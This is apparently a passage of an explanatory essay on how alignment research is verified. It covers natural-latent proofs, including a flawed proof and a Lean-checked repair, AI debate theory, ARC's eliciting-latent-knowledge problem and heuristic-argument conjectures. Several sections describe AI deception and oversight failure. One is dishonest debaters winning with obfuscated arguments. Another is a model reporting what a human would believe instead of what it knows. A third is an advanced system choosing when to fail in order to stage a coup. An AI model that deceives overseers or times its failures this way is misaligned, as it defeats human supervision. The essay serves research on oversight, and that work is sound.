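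Turner later made that last point himself in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, arguing that reward during training strengthens whatever computations led to it. A system trained this way may end up pursuing things that correlate with reward in training, and not necessarily reward itself. The same year, he and Prasad Tadepalli published theorems that no longer required optimality, only that a decision-making process be easy to redirect towards different outcomes by changing its parameters. This brought the mathematics closer to real systems, but somebody still has to show that training has this property in the relevant way.

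Turner later wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, because it might mislead people into thinking that optimal policies are a practical guide to whether trained systems will seek power. He was worried about that inference and was not reporting an error in a proof. A referee or a computer running Lean could have checked every line of the proofs without examining the inference. Checking the proof of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem likewise does not show whether an AI system's preferences are complete, as the theorem assumes. In both cases researchers disagree about whether the AI systems that worry them satisfy a theorem's assumptions, and they would need evidence about how training shapes a system's preferences to find out.

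## Natural abstractions: proofs checked in public

Critics of the coherence arguments accepted the theorems and argued about what they implied. In John Wentworth's research on natural abstractions, readers have also had to work out whether the proofs are correct. Wentworth posts most of his results on LessWrong, often as sketches, and nobody referees them first. Readers check them afterwards, in public, if they think it is worth the time.

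### Why different minds might share concepts

In this work, an abstraction is a summary of a complicated system that leaves out most of the detail but still helps people make predictions. The critical essay *Abstractions are not Natural* summarises the natural abstraction hypothesis as the claim that some abstractions are natural, meaning that we should expect a wide variety of minds to converge on them. If people and AI systems converge, people could look for familiar concepts inside an AI system and use them to specify its goals. Otherwise, the system may have no concept that corresponds to human welfare.

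Wentworth expects convergence because most details have no predictable effect at a distance. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving. It doesn't need to know how each of the cat's hairs moves, because noise drowns out their effect before it reaches the mouse. An animal with quite different goals would need the same facts about the cat.

Details that matter at a distance also tend to leave traces in many places. For example, one can work out how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of it. Wentworth therefore proposed that natural abstractions consist of redundant information, which one can recover from many separate parts of a system.

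### The 2023 review

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed the programme in 2023, after Wentworth had worked on it for about three years. They separated the claim that minds converge from the claim that redundant information is the right mathematical description, and divided these into nine narrower claims. They also tried to state Wentworth's informal theorems precisely and prove them in full, and succeeded with two.

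The first was the telephone theorem, named after the game in which players pass along a whispered message. In a chain of variables X₀ → X₁ → X₂ → …, where each depends only on the one before, the information that Xₜ gives about X₀ cannot increase as t grows. It also can't fall below zero, so it approaches a limit. Chan proved that the distribution P(X₀ | Xₜ), which captures all the information Xₜ gives about X₀, converges too. Any information that survives far along the chain is therefore passed on almost perfectly from one step to the next.

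Lang proved the second, a generalisation of the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem from statistics. If a few numbers capture all the information that a large, sparsely connected system contains about its parameters, then most of the system follows a distribution from the exponential family, which includes the normal distribution and is easy to compute with. Wentworth had hoped to use this to show that natural abstractions take a manageable form, but he told the reviewers that his proof of the connection had failed. He now thought there was an 80 per cent chance that the statement itself was false.

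A third group of claims concerned the definition of redundant information. Wentworth imagined picking one part of a system at a time and redrawing it at random, given the state of the others. Information that survives this process indefinitely must have been present in more than one place. He argued that this information includes everything that survives over long distances in the telephone theorem. Chan, Lang and Jenner could only sketch this argument and were not sure anyone could prove it.

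They also found gaps that better proofs would not fill. The theorems measure how much information one thing gives about another, but not how hard that information is to extract. For example, a well-encrypted text can completely determine the original message, yet nobody can recover the message in practice. Two minds could likewise have the same information about trees without either being able to understand the other's concept.

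The definitions also depend on how one divides the system into variables. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, each one's position gives information about the other's. Describing the same particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them may leave no redundancy. The telephone theorem describes an infinite limit, but a gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away and not to anyone in another galaxy.

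Wentworth had written that the core theory was "80% nailed down". He had also said it was basically proven that our universe can be summarized at large distances by only a few numbers. The reviewers thought this was probably true, but the telephone theorem does not limit how much information survives. They advised readers to judge most of the nine claims on evidence other than the theorems.

### Wentworth's reply

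Wentworth agreed with much of this in the comments. He said he had been "a bit overexcited" about the low-dimensional summaries and was already working on finite distances and on how minds represent abstractions. He rejected the objection about dividing up the system, arguing that physical effects are local, which strongly favours one way of dividing it. A reviewer replied that physicists often describe particles by their centre of mass, which combines the positions of particles that may be far apart.

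They disagreed more about rigour. Wentworth wanted to add formality only when he found the right formality, and said academics spend too much effort making their work defensible. The reviewer accepted that a full proof in the wrong setting is of little use, but thought more precision would help Wentworth find true results faster. Wentworth's approach makes sense while the definitions are still changing, but it leaves readers to work out which claims he has proved. In this case, that took three people and a long technical appendix.

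Nate Soares of MIRI wrote a harsher review soon afterwards. He credited Wentworth with good intuitions but found his technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming" whenever he looked closely.

### Natural latents and the biased coin

Wentworth and David Lorell later built the theory around natural latents, a framework that *Natural Latents: The Math* credits with handling approximation, a major piece missing until then. A latent variable is a quantity that someone uses to explain observations without observing it directly. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observations and Λ a latent variable. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* gives two conditions for Λ to be natural:

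- **Mediation.** Once you know Λ, neither observation tells you anything more about the other, so I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = 0.
- **Redundancy.** Either observation alone tells you as much about Λ as both together, so I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) = 0 and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) = 0.

Here I(A; B | C) is the information, in bits, that A and B give about each other when you already know C. A latent is approximately natural if these quantities are small.

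Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and X₁ and X₂ are the first and second 500 flips. If the first half contains 350 heads, you would expect about 350 in the second. But once you know the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the first half doesn't help you predict the second, so the bias satisfies the mediation condition exactly. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* uses a similar example with a die.

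Either half also reveals the bias to within about two percentage points, so redundancy holds approximately. It does not hold exactly, because seeing both halves would reduce the typical error by a factor of √2. If the bias can take any value, the second half adds about half a bit of information about it, however long the run is.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent like this stochastic, because the flips never determine its exact value. A deterministic natural latent must also be almost certain once you have seen either observation. That means H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) must be small, where H measures the remaining uncertainty in bits. A latent that records only whether the coin favours heads usually passes this test, but it fails the mediation condition, because the first half of the flips still helps you predict whether the second half will have 300 heads or 400. If the latent specifies the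 bias more precisely, mediation improves but the flips no longer determine its value.

### Translating between two agents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents who make the same predictions but explain them with different latent variables. They ask when one agent can be sure that its latents are functions of the other's. If the first agent's latent Λ satisfies the mediation condition, and the second agent's latent Γ can be determined from either observation alone, then Λ determines Γ.

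The proof of the exact case takes only a few lines. Γ is a function of X₁ and also of X₂. Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Γ is independent of itself. Γ therefore has only one possible value given Λ, which means that Λ determines Γ. If each condition holds with an error of at most ε, Λ leaves at most 3ε bits of uncertainty about Γ. When both agents use deterministic natural latents, each can therefore translate the other's. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives another proof of the theorem, which a reader worked out as an exercise.

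The assumption that the agents make the same predictions matters a great deal. Wentworth and Lorell had already found that when the predictions differ very slightly, the latents can differ much more. The theorem also concerns only information, so the reviewers' objection about codes still applies.

An earlier version of the paper used stochastic latents, and Wentworth and Lorell called that version "mediocre" when they announced *Natural Latents*. Deterministic latents gave a cleaner theory but might have excluded many real cases. Restricting the theory to them would lose nothing if every stochastic natural latent had a deterministic counterpart nearly as good.

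### A $500 bounty and a false proof

In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of that conjecture. They wanted the deterministic latent's error to be at most a small multiple of the stochastic one's, such as two or three times. They kept some discretion over larger multiples and said they might pay part of the money for a counterexample. This was close to a target problem, and readers could test ideas against it. One reader posted a distribution for which several obvious deterministic latents had more than five times the stochastic latent's error. Another reader spotted a false statement in the explanation, which the first reader corrected. A later comment gave a deterministic latent with only about 2.5 times the stochastic one's error.

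On 21 August Wentworth and Lorell posted a key lemma, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Jeremy Gillen commented that part of the proof "feels like magic" and that he was suspicious of it. By the next day Wentworth and Lorell had used the lemma in a full proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists"). They closed the bounty and joked that they would accept the money themselves.

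Someone who had read only the post's introductory recap illustrated the problem with the temperature of a room, which affects both whether a mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples. The proof replaces the real temperature with one drawn at random from those that fit the state of the mirror. The new temperature depends on your skin only through the mirror, so it satisfies one of the redundancy conditions exactly. The lemma was supposed to show that the other redundancy error could grow only by a small factor. Other readers congratulated Wentworth and Lorell on the proof.

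Gillen and Alfred Harwood had been about to attempt the bounty but decided to study the published proof instead, as they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). After about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw in one step, then spent several more days confirming it. Lorell helped them strengthen their counterexamples until these showed that the error in this step could grow without limit.

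Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, wrote that the two "showed us that we were wrong". He proved a version of the lemma for a different measure of error, but this did not restore the original theorem.

Gillen and Harwood still believed the conjecture. In their numerical searches, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. They tried to prove the conjecture using three latents that are always available: one that never changes and two that each copy one of the observations.

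A commenter showed that this could not work in general. Suppose two strings of 2k random bits have the same first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared bits are a perfect natural latent, but each of the three simple latents has an error of k bits. This is a small barrier result, since it rules out any proof that relies on those three latents alone.

### A machine-checked proof

Lorell (2026), in *Redux*, announced a new proof in August, after about a month of work with AI models that wrote it in Lean. For any two observations with finitely many possible values, there is a deterministic latent Γ such that, for every latent Λ,

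I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ 1771 × [I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂)]

The failed proof had given a factor of 9. A factor of 1771 shows that some constant works, but it is too large for most practical purposes. If each observation has only two possible values, one of the three simple latents always has a total error of at most half a bit. The theorem improves on this only if the stochastic errors add up to less than about 0.0003 bits.

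Readers soon reduced the factor to 698 and then to 96. Another reader reported that it could not be less than 1.948, which is higher than any ratio the numerical searches had found. The smallest factor that works is still unknown.

Some readers worried that the AI models might have proved something other than the conjecture. One had written the conjecture in Lean by hand before Lorell's announcement. They connected Lorell's proof to that statement and ran it through a stricter checker, so nobody had to trust what the models had said about the proof.

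A similar mistake did occur in a follow-up. A reader used GPT-5.6 to prove a version for any number of observations, then noticed that it covered a weaker kind of natural latent than intended. The Lean proof was valid, but it proved the wrong theorem until the reader extended it.

Lorell had a proof in the logical sense that De Toffoli and Duede distinguish, but not yet in the intelligible one. He called it unfit "for even impolite human company" and said he had not studied its internals carefully. He had no answer when a commenter asked why such a simple conjecture had no simple proof.

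In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell expected the theorem to be the foundation for nearly all their work on natural latents, but the reader who generalised it to more observations did not think it particularly important for the broader programme.

### The second bounty

In May 2025 Wentworth and Lorell had offered another $500 for a related conjecture. They called a variable redundant if it satisfies the redundancy condition with an error of at most ε, and asked whether there is always a largest redundant variable, one that contains everything any other redundant variable contains, up to an error of a small multiple of ε. One reader pointed out that this generalised Gács-Körner common information, an idea from the 1970s, and sketched a possible counterexample.

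Grisha Pochuev later posted a more complete counterexample, with a preprint and code. Let X₁ be a random string of n bits, and let X₂ be a copy of it that is completely erased with probability ε. Each bit is a redundant variable, because X₂ fails to reveal it only with probability ε. But an erasure removes all n bits from X₂ at once, so a variable that contains all of them has an error of about nε. Dropping the bits from the variable after an erasure wouldn't help, because X₁ doesn't show whether the copy was erased. The error therefore exceeds any fixed multiple of ε once n is large enough. Pochuev asked Wentworth and Lorell to assess the argument under the bounty's terms, which allowed partial payment for counterexamples.

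### How this compares with refereeing

Gillen and Harwood found the flaw about eight weeks after the lemma appeared, while the referees of Hales's proof took several years to check a much longer argument. Forum checking can also be very slow. The telephone theorem had been public for about a year and a half before Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote out a full proof, because it was nobody's job. A journal editor would have had to find a referee before publication. On the forum, Wentworth and Lorell cited the false proof in support of their paper within two weeks of posting it.

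Once the checking began, it was thorough. Gillen and Harwood went through the argument step by step, tested it numerically and worked with one of its authors on the counterexamples. They then spent months on the problem itself. Referees rarely do as much, and the specialist who found the gaps in MIRI's online-learning proof in 2016 did not publish a follow-up review of the repair. The 2025 post also has a notice at the top that the proof failed.

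Journal referees are usually unpaid too, but authors who submit to a journal must first write a proof that a stranger can follow. Wentworth left much of that work to his readers. The bounty did not pay them for it. It rewarded a proof of the conjecture, or perhaps a counterexample, and Wentworth and Lorell had closed it before Gillen and Harwood started reading. Harwood had funding from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government body, and Lang worked on the 2023 review during a training programme. Few such people exist. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* puts the whole programme at between one and ten full-time researchers.

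### Evidence from neural networks

Wentworth has said the hypothesis ultimately needs empirical tests, and he began the theory partly to make those tests possible. Chan, Lang and Jenner worried that no major experiment had followed by 2023. Wentworth had run fairly simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits, and said he ran experiments only to find out what was true, not to convince others.

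Other researchers had meanwhile studied whether different neural networks learn the same things, with mixed results. Image-recognition networks often develop similar internal circuits, and researchers have found human chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. But a 2015 comparison found some features in one network that had no counterpart in another. In 2019 Thomas McCoy and colleagues found that copies of the language model BERT generalised differently after separate training runs. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Chan and Neel Nanda trained networks on group theory problems. The networks learned different representations even when they had the same design and saw the data in the same order.

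Shallow Review lists a more favourable result, a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues on their "Platonic representation hypothesis". They checked whether vision models and language models treat the same items as similar. More capable language models agreed more closely with vision models, but the best score was only about 0.16 out of 1.

These experiments give evidence about whether networks converge, but they do not test whether what the networks share is a natural latent. They also can't easily refute the hypothesis, because it concerns "most" minds and a supporter can treat any mismatch as an exception. As a more direct test, Wentworth and Lorell suggested searching datasets for three variables such that each makes the other two approximately independent. Any one of the three is then an approximate natural latent for the other two, and researchers could check whether a trained network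 represents it.

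## Debate and heuristic arguments: alignment questions posed to complexity theorists

Wentworth and Lorell's false proof stood for about eight weeks because few people were both able and willing to check it. Other alignment researchers have tried to find readers by stating their questions in the language of complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or other resources a problem requires. Complexity theorists share basic definitions and methods, so they can judge an answer to a question properly stated in those terms without first accepting a theory of agents.

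### Debate and PSPACE

People can't easily train an AI system to answer questions correctly if they can't check the answers. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Each system gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both systems to win. For example, if one system recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali, the first can point out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second can reply that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge only has to follow this line of argument, rather than consider everything relevant to the choice.

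The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues regarded as an empirical question. To study debate mathematically, they replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. A judge that answers alone can handle problems in P, and one that checks a single system's answer can handle problems in NP. With two debaters, Alice and Bob, Alice wins if she can make a statement that survives every reply from Bob. Each further turn lets the judge decide harder problems. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

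The proof is short because complexity theorists already knew that one can write any PSPACE problem in the form

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

Here q is the question, H is the judge's final check, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Alice chooses the values marked ∃ and Bob chooses those marked ∀. Alice has a winning strategy if the answer is yes, and Bob has one if it is no. Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer studied such contests in 1981.

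For example, suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many primes there are below 100. There are 25, but Alice claims there are 26. She has to say how many are below 50 and how many are not, and she answers 15 and 11. Bob knows that the second figure should be 10, so he asks her to split that range in the same way. After about seven splits, Alice is making a false claim about a single number, which the judge can test. For numbers of n binary digits, the debate takes about n steps, although there are 2ⁿ numbers in the range.

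Judges may not have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how much human oversight a debate needs by how many queries the judge makes to the transcript. It shows that any problem debate can decide has a debate in which the number of queries grows only logarithmically with the length of the question.

Irving and colleagues called their complexity results "analogies only", since they did not expect trainable systems to solve all of PSPACE. They also ran a small experiment in which two agents together revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The classifier was right 88.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.4 per cent for six pixels chosen at random.

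### Obfuscated arguments

Bob could win the argument about primes because he knew which half of the range contained the lie. The theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power, so he always knows. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported what happened when people debated physics questions in front of human judges.

At first, dishonest debaters won by being evasive or ambiguous, so Barnes and Christiano changed the rules. One change was cross-examination, which in a debate between AI systems means saving a copy of a debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask this copy what the statement meant, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute. A debater who changes the meaning of a claim will therefore contradict the copy. For debaters with unlimited computing power, this rule extends the theorem beyond PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems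 whose solutions may take exponentially long to check.

None of the changes stopped a tactic called the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument with a few flawed steps and neither side knows where the flaws are. The honest debater can say only that something must be wrong somewhere. If one step in a thousand is flawed, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. A dishonest debater can make the same claim about a long honest argument, and most checks will find no flaw in either argument.

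Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but identifying it would be a step towards factoring the number, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument, but the arguments in the physics debates, about a melting iceberg or a ball on a string, were harder to tell from honest ones.

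They called their earlier hopes "overly optimistic". If the debaters can use only polynomial time, judges can trust only conclusions in MA, a class much like NP except that the checker may use randomness. An expert or an AI system may have good reason to be 90 per cent confident in an answer without being able to write an argument that a layperson can check at every step.

Irving and others had already noticed that optimal play might be too hard to compute. The trials with people showed that debaters could exploit this in ordinary language, often enough to matter. The 2018 theorem remained correct, but it did not account for the debaters' limits, and the trials were needed to show how serious that omission was.

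### Debaters with limited computing power

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) gave the honest debater, who argues for the correct answer, a time limit. They proved that for the problems their protocol covers, this debater still has a strategy that wins more often than not, even against an opponent with unlimited time.

They achieved this by no longer splitting claims step by step. Instead, a debater must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, and the opponent can search it for a bad step. A debater who claims that RSA-2048 has no factors can no longer say so in two lines, because a full argument would have to rule out an impossibly large number of candidates. But an honest debater must write out everything too, so an AI system that had written some software would have to document how and why every piece of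 it worked. A polynomial number of steps may also be far too many for any real system to produce.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues tried to restore the shorter debates. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into q subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim and does not have to find the flaw. Alice then chooses one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She splits that subclaim, and they continue for d rounds until they reach a question a person can judge directly. Alice earns a reward if Bob's later estimates, or the human's answer, show that he was wrong in the direction she named.

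Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. The one Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob is wrong by only ten percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he is wrong by about one point, and she earns very little.

Bob could use the same caution against an honest argument. If Alice gives a correct proof with 100 steps, he can give each step a 99 per cent chance of being correct and still claim that exactly one is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε > 0, giving each subclaim the wrong answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. A proof that needs all 100 of its steps has ρ = 100. If two thirds of studies support a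 drug, the claim that most do has ρ = 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority.

By the theorem, if Alice has a ρ-stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it, she can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) whatever Bob does. If she argues dishonestly, some Bob who needs only moderately more computation than she does limits her average reward to roughly 1/ρ^(d+1) times the proportion of questions she gets right. Developers could therefore tell from Alice's average reward whether training had worked.

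This answers Barnes and Christiano under conditions that a developer would have to meet:

- **Alice needs a stable argument.** The protocol rejects correct arguments that depend on every step, as most mathematical proofs do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for those.
- **The debates have to be affordable.** Bob's cost grows in proportion to 2³ᑫ, which is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten. Training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates before it gives a useful signal, or about a million if ρ is 4 and there are ten rounds.
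- **Training has to find Bob.** The proof constructs him with a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody can run it. It shows only that a small enough Bob exists.
- **The human answers at the end must be right.** The guarantee also holds on average over questions, so it does not exclude errors on particular ones.

The first preprint also had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. The definition used conditional probabilities, which describe how likely one subclaim is given others, while the corrected version uses the probability of each subclaim by itself. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, theoretical computer scientists at Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin, found and fixed the error, and the revised paper of July 2026 lists them as authors. MIRI's online-learning paper also had a faulty proof, but the stranger who found the faults only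 suggested repairs and never published a review of the amended version. In the debate case, trained outsiders could see exactly what the theorem claimed and had reason to stay and repair it.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In December 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described a problem they called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), an outside visitor's account, explains it with an AI system that predicts security-camera footage to prevent bank robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the system may correctly predict that the footage will look normal, while something inside it represents that the money is gone. The problem is how to train the system to report that fact.

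ARC worked on the problem as a game between two roles. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a scenario in which the method produces a system that doesn't report what it knows. The builder then changes the method or starts again. The scenario only has to be possible, because ARC wanted a method that would work in the worst case.

The builder might begin by training the system on questions whose answers people already know. The breaker replies that the system might learn to predict what a person watching the footage would believe and give that as its answer. It would then answer every training question correctly but still be wrong about the burglar. The builder might then favour the simplest system that gives the right answers. The breaker replies that if the AI represents the world in concepts very unlike ours, imitating a person may be simpler than translating those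 concepts.

In January 2022 ARC offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposals to solve ELK. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. The contest attracted many people who had never worked on alignment, and ARC reported that some of the ideas and counterexamples were new to it. ELK was clear enough for outsiders to attempt, but they could not settle it without ARC's own researchers, who decided whether a counterexample was plausible and how much a broken proposal was worth. Wentworth and Lorell, by contrast, offered bounties for the proof of a mathematical statement.

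The visitor wrote that ELK made sense philosophically but was hard to turn into experiments on current models. Anthropic still lists it among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise, unlike those with public benchmarks.

### Heuristic arguments and the no-coincidence conjecture

ARC then looked for a way to explain a model's behavior. If one could explain why predicted footage normally looks fine (the money is in the vault), one might detect when it looks fine for another reason (someone has taped a photograph over the lens). ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. A full proof about a large neural network is probably infeasible, so ARC turned to heuristic arguments, which give a reasonable estimate without a proof. They usually treat two things as independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. Mathematicians reason this way when they expect infinitely many twin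 primes (pairs such as 11 and 13).

This approach depends on explanations existing. Eric Neyman's 2025 paper for the Alignment Research Center, *A computational no-coincidence principle*, starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's suggestion that any outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason behind it. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, for example, we would expect someone to be able to explain why, even without a proof. Neyman turns this suggestion into a conjecture about circuits.

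A reversible circuit sends different inputs to different outputs, so one can always recover the input. Let C be such a circuit with 3n bits of input and 3n bits of output. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives C and a string of advice w, such that:

1. For every C with property P, there is some w, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, w) = 1.
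2. For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, there is no such w.

With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so the expected number of such outputs would be about 1,024. The chance that there are none is about e^(−1024), or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason, such as one that flips every bit. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has it for a reason, that the reason can be written down fairly briefly, and that V can recognise it while rejecting nearly all random circuits.

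Neyman had discarded two earlier versions. The first concerned circuits that output 1 on every input, and it had two faults. V could test those circuits by trying a few random inputs, without needing an explanation, and many kinds of random circuit output the same value on every input. The second version fixed only the first fault. Neyman acknowledges that the current version may also turn out to be trivial, in which case ARC would revise it.

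If V had to reject every circuit that lacks property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a famous open question. That equality would mean that whenever an NP problem has no solution, there is a short proof that none exists. Most complexity theorists doubt this. Neyman lets V wrongly accept some circuits, which gives a weaker claim that he thinks is new and hopes complexity theorists will find interesting for its own sake.

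To show the connection, he takes any circuit D and builds a reversible one that leaves the last n bits unchanged when D outputs 1 and flips them when D outputs 0. He writes that the new circuit has property P exactly when D outputs 1 for some input. In fact, it has P exactly when D never outputs 1, since a single 1 leaves the zeros in place. The error is harmless, and a reader can correct it in a minute without any opinion about AI.

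The conjecture may never be proved, however. Neyman thinks that if it is true, it is probably independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. Someone might still find a particular V that appears to work. A refutation would matter more to ARC, which might lose confidence that neural networks can be explained in its sense and change direction. According to the introduction to the Alignment Forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and had not worked on it directly for some time, though its whole agenda partly relies on it.

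Nobody seems to have published a proof or a refutation of the conjecture, but outsiders have studied it. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that under one extra assumption, the figure of 99 per cent can be raised arbitrarily close to 100. In a paper listed in Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson worked out when random wide neural networks give nearly independent outputs, and proposed such networks as another setting for the conjecture. Hilton, who works at ARC, told a reader that ARC would abandon the conjecture if more than a tiny fraction of random reversible circuits had property P, because the property would then no longer be an outrageous coincidence.

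### Competing with random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) changed its main goal in 2025. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes an attempt to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic. Sampling is impractical for very rare events. If a catastrophe requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a million, observing it would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knew that the failures were independent could instead estimate each failure's probability from about a million samples and multiply the results.

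The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) new "matching sampling principle" states that every type of network has an estimator that, given a short explanation of a particular network, predicts its average output in about the time that sampling would take and with no more error. The first version had a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. The second version requires the estimator to answer a randomly chosen question about the network and to be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, the estimator may not assume that inputs it hasn't examined resemble those it has. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs examined, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Sampling would suggest an average of 1, but a mechanistic estimator must answer 100/2ⁿ until someone gives it a reason to expect more 1s.

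The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has research problems that outside specialists could solve. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a June 2026 personal account by one of its researchers, reports an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple random networks more efficiently than sampling does. The researcher calls such work "great for parcelling out to academics", who could each take a type of function they already understand. ARC has also started a public contest to improve its algorithms.

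Trained networks are harder because ARC has to find their structure and describe it to the estimator. According to the same account, ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. Cryptography adds a difficulty much like a barrier result. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If they are right, no method that examines only a finished network can work in the worst case, so ARC plans to follow the network's structure as it forms during training.

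### Recruiting a jury

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body where Irving was chief scientist, has tried to bring in theorists on a larger scale. In 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million. The project offers researchers from any discipline up to £1 million, according to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, which lists backers that include Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.

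The Alignment Project publishes lists of problems by field. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, UK AISI asks for formal guarantees and impossibility results about ways for people or weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones, including when these methods have desirable equilibria. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* concentrates on areas that AISI thinks the AI safety community underrates. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, AISI acknowledges that many of its alignment questions are about debate and related methods, and promises to develop other areas in similar detail. A newcomer is therefore most likely to find precise questions where Irving and his colleagues have already done the formal work.

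AISI also held an invitation-only conference in London in October 2025. Irving (2025) advertised it in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, a post on a chat forum for Lean users, and wanted experts in complexity theory and other fields who had never worked on safety. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University who advises the project, told AISI that provable guarantees suit problems where a solution must withstand optimisation pressure. Irving has since moved to a new nonprofit. Its launch post, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, argues that alignment still has no large organisation devoted to theory, although it describes ARC and another group as growing.

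### Whether the new questions are still the old ones

A complexity theorist can confirm the theorem about prover-estimator debate without confirming that important arguments are stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stability in empirical science and law, where people combine many uncertain pieces of evidence. This is plausible for a review of drug trials but less clear for a safety argument about an AI system, because such an argument might fail if one assumption is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also say that a full safety case based on debate "has a lot more holes to fill".

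*UK AISI's Alignment Team* identifies another gap in its research agenda, which is that guarantees from learning theory usually allow a small proportion ε of failures and treat them as random. A sufficiently advanced AI system might be able to choose when it fails, and even a one-in-a-million failure rate is little reassurance if the one failure is a coup. AISI therefore expects such guarantees to be only one part of the case for a system's safety.

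The theory of debate has moved closer to the original problem. The 2018 theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano's human trials showed that this hid a failure, and the later theorems dropped the assumption. Theorists could check each result, but they needed the trials to learn which assumption to remove.

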